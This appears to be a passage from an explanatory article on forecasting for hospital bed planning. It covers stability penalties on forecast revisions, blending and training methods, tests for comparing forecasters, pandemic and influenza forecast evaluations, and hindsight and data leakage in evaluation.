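Augenblick and Rabin applied this test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their probabilities moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and people who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. Prices in a large sports-betting market passed the test once the researchers removed very rapid fluctuations. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) reports that movement in Americans' expectations of their own wages was more than five times what it should have been. Careless survey answers inflate this figure, although the paper's simulations suggest that measurement error alone is unlikely to explain it.

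These people overreacted, but Nordhaus's forecasters reacted too slowly. The strength of the news may explain part of the difference. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. If people who forecast bed need do the same, their routine weekly revisions will be too large and their revisions at the start of an epidemic will be too small. Penalizing all revisions equally would improve the weekly revisions but make the epidemic ones worse.

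### What happens when a score penalises revisions

An organisation tired of changing forecasts might score its forecasters on stability as well as accuracy. Suppose it adds the squared error to $\lambda$ times the squared revision. A forecaster who previously reported $f$ and now believes the mean is $m$ gets the best expected score by reporting

$$x = \frac{m + \lambda f}{1+\lambda}$$

When $\lambda$ is 0.5, a forecaster who earlier forecast 100 and now believes 120 does best by reporting 113 rather than 120, so the combined score is not proper.

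The distortion accumulates when successive news moves the forecast in the same direction. If a worsening epidemic raises the honest forecast by 6 beds each week, a forecaster who follows the formula will soon forecast 3 beds too few every week until the rise ends. A penalty on revisions would have given American utilities another reason to lower their forecasts slowly after 1973.

Scores for whole distributions have the same problem. Ma and colleagues add a penalty to the energy score based on the distance between successive distributions, and acknowledge that it also penalizes the natural narrowing of a forecast as its date approaches. In the example where expected need stays at 100 beds and the spread falls from 20 to 12, the Wasserstein distance between the two forecasts is 6.4 beds. A forecaster could avoid that penalty by overstating the uncertainty in the last forecast or understating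 it in the first.

### Putting the cost of change into the plan

The best argument for such penalties is that changing a plan costs money. Caljon, Vercauteren and colleagues (2025), in *Using Dynamic Loss Weighting to Boost Improvements in Forecast Stability*, say that a planner who could measure the costs could find the best balance between accuracy and stability, but that these costs are often hard to measure. They add that steadier forecasts may be worth a small loss of accuracy if they prevent needless overrides.

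When the planner knows the cost of changing the plan, however, the planner can account for it in the plan without distorting the forecast. Suppose the district has planned for 117 beds, based on a forecast of 100 with a spread of 20. The final forecast is 120 with a spread of 12. As before, a missing bed costs 4 units and an empty one costs 1. Each bed the district adds or cancels costs half a unit.

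Adding a bed is worthwhile only if it saves more than half a unit on average. Where $F$ is the chance that need is at or below the number of beds already planned, the condition is

$$4(1-F) - F > 0.5$$

The district should therefore add beds until the plan reaches the 0.7 quantile, cancel beds only if the plan is above the 0.9 quantile, and do nothing between the two. With the new forecast, these quantiles are 126 and 135 beds. The table compares this rule with the alternatives, assuming that the forecaster's true belief is correct.

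| Forecast reported | How the district plans | Beds opened | Chance of running short | Cost of shortages and empty beds | Cost of changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | Ignores the cost of changes | 130 | 20% | 16.8 | 6.6 | 23.4 |
| 120 | Allows for the cost of changes | 126 | 30% | 17.7 | 4.7 | 22.4 |
| 113 | Ignores the cost of changes | 123 | 39% | 19.8 | 3.3 | 23.1 |
| 113 | Allows for the cost of changes | 120 | 51% | 24.5 | 1.4 | 25.9 |

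The penalised forecast of 113 has a small advantage over the honest one if the district ignores the cost of changes, but this depends on the penalty happening to suit the district's costs. The cheapest option is an honest forecast with a plan that allows for the cost of changes. The most expensive is for both the forecaster and the district to allow for it, which is the same mistake as adding one safety margin on top of another.

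Reporting 113 also causes the same problem as an unlabelled margin, because a neighbouring district that can rebook nurses at no cost needs the original 120. The simple rule above assumes there will be no later chance to revise. If more updates were coming, the district would also have to consider whether to wait, which makes the calculation harder but doesn't require a different forecast. Godahewa and colleagues cite a method by Herrera and Thomas (2009) that makes production plans much steadier at a slightly higher cost.

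### Noise that carries no information

Some forecasts change even without new information, because many machine-learning methods have a random element. Klee and Xia trained several models ten times each on sales from Walmart and the Ecuadorian grocer Favorita, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the random sequence. They measured the standard deviation of each set of ten forecasts as a share of its mean. For the neural network DeepAR on the Walmart data, the median share was 6%, and a tenth of the sets had a share of at least 19%.

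Noise of this kind affects revisions much more than accuracy. Suppose each of the district's four successive forecasts contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 4 beds. The error spread of the last forecast rises only from 12 to 12.6 beds. But each revision contains the noise from two forecasts, so the total variance of the three revisions rises from 256 to 352, over a third more than the news alone would produce. Removing the noise would improve both stability and accuracy.

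Averaging several models is a common way to make forecasts more stable. In Klee and Xia's tests, an ensemble of twelve models kept the variation between runs below 5% for at least nine forecasts in ten. The ensemble was also more accurate than the individual models on the Walmart data, but less accurate on the Favorita data. Klee and Xia had tuned the individual neural networks but not those in the ensemble, which may explain part of the gap. Because the experiment kept the data fixed, it doesn't show how much the ensemble would reduce revisions when new data arrive. Weather forecasts provide some evidence on that. Van Belle and colleagues report that Zsoter, Buizza and Richardson found that the average of an ensemble changed less between updates than a single forecast did, especially at long horizons.

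Another option is to retrain less often while still feeding the model new data. Van Belle and colleagues describe a study of this approach by Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024). Exponential smoothing forecasts became more stable when the researchers chose a new model less often and re-estimated fewer of its settings, and accuracy was similar or better. LightGBM, which combines many decision trees, also stayed about as accurate, but its forecasts became slightly less stable. Decision trees split data at sharp thresholds, so a small change in recent sales can push a product across a threshold and shift its forecast abruptly. Retraining less often can save a retailer computing time with either method, but it may not make the forecasts more stable.

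### Blending with earlier forecasts

Godahewa and colleagues tested a method that works with any forecaster, including a person. Each new forecast is a weighted average of the latest calculation and the forecast already published for the same date. A penalised forecaster would follow the same formula, with a $\lambda$ of 0.5 corresponding to a weight of one third on the earlier forecast. But with this method, the organisation chooses the weight openly and can keep the original forecast.

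They applied it to five forecasting methods on four datasets. The table shows changes relative to the unblended forecasts for the neural network N-BEATS on 48,000 monthly series from the M4 competition, and for LightGBM on daily Walmart sales from M5.

| Weight on earlier forecast | N-BEATS error | N-BEATS revisions | LightGBM error | LightGBM revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.6% | −10% | −0.2% | −21% |
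| 0.5 | +0.6% | −42% | −0.3% | −46% |
| 0.8 | +7.1% | −73% | −0.1% | −73% |
| 1 (never revise) | +18.0% | −100% | +2.7% | −100% |

If blending makes forecasts more accurate, the original revisions were larger than the new data justified. Blending improved accuracy on the M5 data even with a weight of 0.8, and a shop that never revised its forecasts would have lost less than 3% in accuracy. Daily sales of single products are mostly noise, so a few more days of data add little. The monthly M4 series have stronger trends and seasons, and keeping old forecasts made them much less accurate. The right weight therefore depends on the data, and a planner should choose it by testing on past forecasts.

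Blending reduces a revision whether it was caused by noise or by an epidemic. A district that usually gives half the weight to its earlier forecast needs a way to suspend that rule when something important happens.

### Stability terms in training

Developers can also build stability into a model. In 2023 Van Belle, Crevits and Verbeke trained a version of N-BEATS to minimise

$$(1-\lambda)\times\text{error} + \lambda\times\text{revision}$$

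where the revision term compares forecasts of the same period from two successive origins. This looks like the improper score above, but the developers use it only for training. They can train models with several values of $\lambda$, judge them on new data by accuracy alone, and reject any penalty that does harm. According to Caljon and colleagues, some values gave steadier forecasts without loss of accuracy, and some even improved accuracy, perhaps because the penalty stopped the model from fitting noise.

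If the penalty is too high, the model can get stuck on a useless solution, such as predicting zero for everything. Caljon and colleagues therefore varied the penalty during training, and found that some ways of varying it made forecasts even steadier without making them less accurate.

Godahewa and colleagues compared the 2023 method with blending. On the M3 monthly data, the 2023 method reduced revisions by 26% and error by 0.6%. On the larger M4 set, it reduced revisions by 18% but raised error by 1.6%. Blending with a weight of 0.4 reduced revisions on M4 by 32% and left accuracy almost unchanged. Since blending needs no retraining, an organisation has good reason to try it first.

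Training may be more useful where only part of the distribution matters. Van Belle and colleagues' 2026 method predicts all quantiles and can concentrate the penalty on some of them, such as the high quantiles that determine stock levels. In tests on two datasets, it reduced revisions without a substantial loss of forecast quality. Earlier work on bell-curve forecasts also made the distributions steadier without making them worse, but it didn't produce the clear gains in accuracy seen with point forecasts. This may be because the penalty makes the model less likely to predict more uncertainty at longer horizons.

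Planners should check which kind of stability a method improves. In *Accuracy-Preserving Stability Regularization for Large-Scale Retail Demand Forecasting*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) penalised differences between forecasts for consecutive days. Their forecasts became about 7% smoother, with root mean squared error within 0.72% of the standard model's. This improved horizontal stability, but the study did not measure revisions.

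Ma and colleagues used their combined accuracy and stability score, with $\lambda$ at 0.5, to train a seasonal statistical model on 414 hourly series from M4. They compared it with the same model fitted in the usual way, by minimising the error one hour ahead. For the median series, the variance among successive forecasts of the same hour fell by 15.8%. Squared error was 3.9% higher one hour ahead but lower from three hours onwards, by up to about 6% at 9 to 12 hours ahead.

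These results don't show that penalising revisions improves accuracy. The new training also asked the model to forecast well at all horizons up to 24 hours, which could explain the gains by itself, and the study has no comparison with $\lambda$ set to zero. This explanation is more likely because accuracy at long horizons improved further when Ma and colleagues gave distant hours as much weight as near ones. They also say that accuracy should usually take precedence over stability, which is mainly useful for choosing between forecasts of similar accuracy. Their score doesn't yet work that way, because it penalises a revision that corrects an error as heavily as one of the same size that increases it.

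## Whether a good record will last

A planner who hires a forecaster because of last year's record assumes that next year's forecasts will be about as good. This is safe only if the forecaster has performance stability, meaning that accuracy, bias and calibration stay much the same from one period to the next. A forecaster can be stable and still perform poorly, for example by always forecasting 8 beds too few.

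Biases that cancel over a year can hide large changes in performance. A forecaster might be 10 beds too high in calm months and 10 too low in surges, with each making up half the year. A district that opens the forecast's 0.8 quantile would then run short in 23% of weeks, close to the 20% it planned for. But it would run short in 9% of calm weeks and 37% of surge weeks, and its average shortfall would be 0.8 beds across all calm weeks and 5.0 across all surge weeks. Neighbouring districts are also least likely to have beds to lend during a surge.

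Combining different quantities can also hide forecasting failures. In August 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its expectations for hospital admissions the coming winter. According to CDC's *2025-2026 Respiratory Disease Season Outlook Evaluation*, the combined peak for COVID-19, influenza and RSV (a common respiratory virus) fell within the expected range, but the individual diseases did not behave as experts had expected.

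### Testing from many dates

An evaluator needs forecasts from many dates to see whether performance changes. In rolling-origin testing, the evaluator picks an early date, fits the method to the data up to that date and records its forecasts for each horizon. The evaluator then moves forward a week and repeats this until the record ends. The evaluator must also choose the method's settings using only earlier data. Ahmed (2026), in *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions*, recommends choosing them in a development period and freezing them before the final test. For a human forecaster, the evaluator can use a dated archive of past forecasts instead.

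The evaluator can then plot the mean error, coverage and average score over a moving window, separately for each horizon. A short window is noisy. If errors have a spread of 20 beds, an unbiased forecaster's mean error over 13 weeks can easily fall between −11 and +11 beds. A 52-week window narrows this range to about ±5 beds, but an eight-week surge in which forecasts are 10 beds too low moves the 52-week mean by only 1.5 beds.

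### Comparing two forecasters

Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard test for comparing two forecasters in 1995. The evaluator chooses a loss, which can be the planner's own cost, and calculates the difference $d_t$ between the two forecasters' losses in each period. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error:

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega/n}}, \qquad \hat\omega = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{k=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_k$$

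Here $n$ is the number of periods, $h$ is the horizon, $\hat\gamma_0$ is the variance of the differences and $\hat\gamma_k$ is the covariance between differences $k$ periods apart. The formula includes the covariances because many of the same unexpected events cause errors in four-week-ahead forecasts made in successive weeks. A value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. When errors stay correlated for longer than the horizon, the evaluator has to include more covariances.

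Suppose one forecaster's plans cost the district 5 units a week less than another's over a year, and the weekly differences have a standard deviation of 15. If the weeks are independent, the standard error is 2.1 and the test statistic is 2.4, which is significant. If the differences in neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each further week between them, the standard error rises to 3.6 and the test statistic falls to 1.4. The 52 weeks then provide as much evidence as 17 independent ones. The district would need about 71 independent weeks, or about 212 correlated ones (four years), to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

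Adding more places provides less new evidence when their results are correlated. If the differences in fifty states have a correlation of 0.3 with one another, a week of results from all fifty provides about as much evidence as a week from three independent states. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, cite such correlations as one reason rigorous comparisons of epidemic models are difficult.

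A block bootstrap allows for both kinds of correlation. The evaluator repeatedly draws blocks of consecutive dates at random, keeping all places together, and recalculates the average difference each time to see how much it varies. Ahmed's software uses six-month blocks. A two-year record contains only four separate blocks of that length, so the method can't make up for a short record.

The Diebold-Mariano test can also miss a reversal. If one forecaster is 10 units a week cheaper than another in the first year and 10 units more expensive in the second, the average difference is zero. Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test (2010) calculates a similar statistic in every moving window and checks whether the largest crosses a limit. The limit must be higher than 1.96 because the test uses many windows, and it is about 2.8 when each window is half as long as the record. In this example, ignoring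 correlation between weeks, the statistic reaches about 4 in each year, with opposite signs.

Testing window by window is less sensitive than applying the Diebold-Mariano test to the whole record. With a 26-week window in a two-year record, the limit is about 3.1, so the average difference in some window has to exceed 9 units a week to be detected. The Diebold-Mariano test needs a difference of only 2.9. A planner with only one or two years of data will therefore detect only large reversals.

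Tests for forecast breakdown can be used on a single forecaster. In a 2009 paper, Giacomini and Rossi took a model's loss on each later forecast, subtracted its average loss on the data used to fit it, and tested whether this "surprise loss" averaged more than zero. If the spread of the district's errors rises from 20 beds to 25, the mean squared error rises from 400 to 625. A one-sided test has an 80% chance of detecting this increase after about 55 weeks, if the errors are independent and follow a bell curve and the earlier loss is known precisely. A positive result can occur even when the world has not changed, because a model that fits noise in its training data also does worse on new data.

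### Coverage in the pandemic

Gerding and colleagues tested allocations using forecasts of hospital admissions from the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which also collected forecasts of deaths and cases. Cramer and colleagues evaluated 28 models that forecast weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead between April 2020 and October 2021. The table shows results for six of them. Its last column divides each model's weighted interval score (WIS) by that of a baseline that repeats the latest week's figure, so lower is better.

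| Model | Outcomes inside 95% interval | Outcomes inside 50% interval | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDhub-ensemble | 90% | 53% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 93% | 56% | 0.63 |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 84% | 41% | 0.75 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 52% | 22% | 0.75 |
| COVIDhub-baseline | 88% | 51% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 31% | 9% | 1.37 |

The ensemble performed well on average, but this did not guarantee good forecasts during a surge. Cramer and colleagues examined selected waves and found that in some, including those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95% of outcomes, but only because they were very wide. Forecasts were generally too low while deaths were rising and too high while deaths were falling.

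Rankings also changed, and every model ranked first for some combination of place, week and horizon. The ensemble ranked first less often than any other model, but it was the only one in the top half more than three-quarters of the time. Its worst week for forecasts made four weeks ahead was in early December 2020, during the winter surge, when 15 of 26 other models ranked above it.

Case forecasts failed more badly. Lopez, Cramer and colleagues (2024) evaluated 9.7 million of them in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*. The 95% intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes during the growth phases of the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. Coverage was highest when cases were low and steady. In November 2020 the ensemble's intervals contained fewer than half of the outcomes even one week ahead. After repeated failures, CDC stopped publishing case forecasts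 in December 2021. In its last set, cases in most places fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

Evaluators identify growth phases from later data, and grouping forecasts by outcome in this way makes even perfect ones look too low during growth. This can explain only part of the failure. Correct 95% intervals miss 5% of outcomes in the long run. Even if every miss occurred during growth, coverage there could fall below 50% only if growth took up less than a tenth of the time. Most teams' intervals also contained far fewer outcomes than stated over the whole period, where forecasts were not grouped by outcome.

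Deaths were probably easier to forecast than cases because they follow cases. Rising cases gave forecasters some warning that deaths would rise, but there was no equally reliable early sign for cases. A hospital can reasonably put more trust in a forecaster's record if a similar warning will be available in the next surge.

A record may also look good because it ends before a period that is harder to forecast. The LNQ-ens1 model did best on most of Lopez and colleagues' measures and had coverage of at least 90% at national, state and county level. Its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so nobody knows whether it would have kept its lead.

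### From one flu season to the next

Influenza returns every winter, so researchers can check whether last season's best forecaster is still the best. Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten seasons in *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* and found that no type of model consistently outperformed the others. CDC's ensemble was among the top forecasts every year. Teams that had taken part for longer tended to be more accurate, and the relationship was statistically significant in four seasons. These teams may have improved with experience, but weaker teams may also have dropped out sooner.

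If some models are reliably better, giving them more weight should improve the ensemble. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts for influenza* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tested this by weighting models according to their scores over the previous two, four or six weeks, then combining their forecasts with either a weighted median or a weighted mean. The table shows the WIS of four versions for national hospital admissions, relative to CDC's unweighted median. A value below 1 means weighting helped.

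| Ensemble | 2022–23 | 2023–24 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, six weeks of scores | 0.97 | 0.91 | 1.08 |
| Median, four weeks of scores | 0.97 | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| Mean, two weeks of scores | 2.32 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Mean, six weeks of scores | 3.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The six-week median beat the unweighted ensemble in the first two seasons but lost to it in the third. The two-week mean had more than twice the unweighted ensemble's score in the first season, but the best score in the third. Frutos and colleagues suggest that short windows suit seasons with rapid changes, such as 2024–25, which had several peaks. This is plausible, but to choose a window on that basis, a planner would have to know in advance what kind of season was coming. Frutos and colleagues conclude that the unweighted median may remain preferable until an alternative does better more consistently.

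The unweighted ensemble's calibration also changed. Its 95% intervals for national admissions contained 81% of outcomes in 2022–23, 91% in 2023–24 and 92% in 2024–25. Performance also varied within seasons. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* reports that the ensemble beat 27 of 28 models, but its 50% interval missed both the rise in November and the fall in January. Across models, coverage was lowest in the week admissions peaked.

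A model's accuracy can improve while its calibration gets worse. *Generative diffusion models for spatiotemporal influenza forecasting* (2026) reports that an AI model called Influpaint ranked 24th of 27 in 2023–24 and was among the top models a year later. Its 90% intervals contained 72% of outcomes in the first season but only 53% in the second. A hospital that chose Influpaint for its improved ranking and relied on its upper quantiles would have run short far more often than it intended.

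European and British forecasts had similar weaknesses. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2026) covers 26 European countries over two winters. The ensemble was usually better than its member models, but its intervals tended to be too narrow, and its advantage shrank in certain weeks, probably in part because fewer teams submitted forecasts. In England, the UK Health Security Agency's 90% intervals for influenza admissions usually contained more than 90% of outcomes, but coverage dropped in mid-November 2024, when admissions rose earlier than expected (Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues, *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, 2026).

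### Tests with corrected data

Hospitals and statistical agencies often correct their figures after publishing them. Suppose a hospital first reports 90 admissions for last week and later corrects this to 100. A forecaster who repeats the latest figure predicts 90 for this week, and the outcome is 105. The real error was 15, but an evaluator who reruns the method on the corrected data will get a forecast of 100 and record an error of 5.

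The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University measured this effect by running the same influenza model on the data available at the time and on the later corrected data. According to Delphi's *season summary 2025*, the corrected data improved the model's scores by about 20% in 2024–25. The improvement was largest while admissions were rising and at the peak, when errors were about twice as large as in other phases. Testing on corrected data therefore overstated the model's performance most when a hospital would have most needed its forecasts. For COVID-19, the corrected data made no clear difference.

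To avoid this, an evaluator needs an archive of the data as they stood on each date. Ahmed's proposed test uses ALFRED, an archive of past versions of economic statistics, to reconstruct the information available when each forecast was made. The evaluator must also decide in advance which version of the outcome counts. Ahmed distinguishes the first published figure from the figure as it stood 180 days later, since a method that predicts one well may be worse at predicting the other.

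Hindsight can also enter through the method's settings. Kennedy and colleagues took the models the UK Health Security Agency had combined each week and reran them with corrected data and the settings in use at the end of the season. The reruns usually did better than the forecasts the agency had issued. The data corrections averaged only 1.3% for COVID-19 and 4% for influenza, so the later settings probably explain much of the improvement, although the reruns may also have benefited from a different way of combining models.

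The agency's live record has a gap because it paused forecasting over Christmas, when influenza admissions peaked, and hospitals had to rely on older forecasts. Some models also joined late in the season, so their averages left out weeks that were harder to forecast. An evaluator should compare forecasters only on weeks that all of them forecast, and separately count the weeks each one missed.

### Models that may have seen the answers

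Pretrained time-series models create a further problem, because their training data may include the outcomes they are supposed to predict. An evaluator can give such a model only the data available in January 2020, but its developers may have trained it on data up to 2024. As Ahmed points out, restricting the input does not remove what the model has already learned.

Removing the test series from the training data may not be enough to prevent leakage. If a developer leaves out one airport's passenger numbers but includes a hundred others, the model can still learn that air travel collapsed in spring 2020. A safer test uses only dates after the training data end, which requires the evaluator to know the end date. Ahmed treats overlap with the training data as something to audit for each model, and does not claim that any particular model has seen its test data. Ahmed has so far tested the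 software only on synthetic data, and so does not estimate how much leakage inflates real scores.

Live tests avoid both kinds of hindsight, because forecasters submit forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. FluSight and the COVID-19 Forecast Hub work this way. For live tests in general, Ahmed recommends recording the time of each forecast and a digital fingerprint of its contents, so that anyone can check later that nobody altered the forecast.

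The drawback of live records is that they grow slowly, while methods change quickly. Delphi's *season summary 2025 presentation* lists four versions of the group's influenza forecast between 21 November 2024 and 15 January 2025. The forecast's average score for the season therefore combines results from different versions, the last of which was not in use during the early weeks.

A new pretrained model has an even shorter record. If its training data end in June and a hospital considers it in December, only 26 weeks are free of possible leakage. With the correlation assumed earlier, those weeks provide about as much evidence as nine independent weeks, and they may not include a surge.
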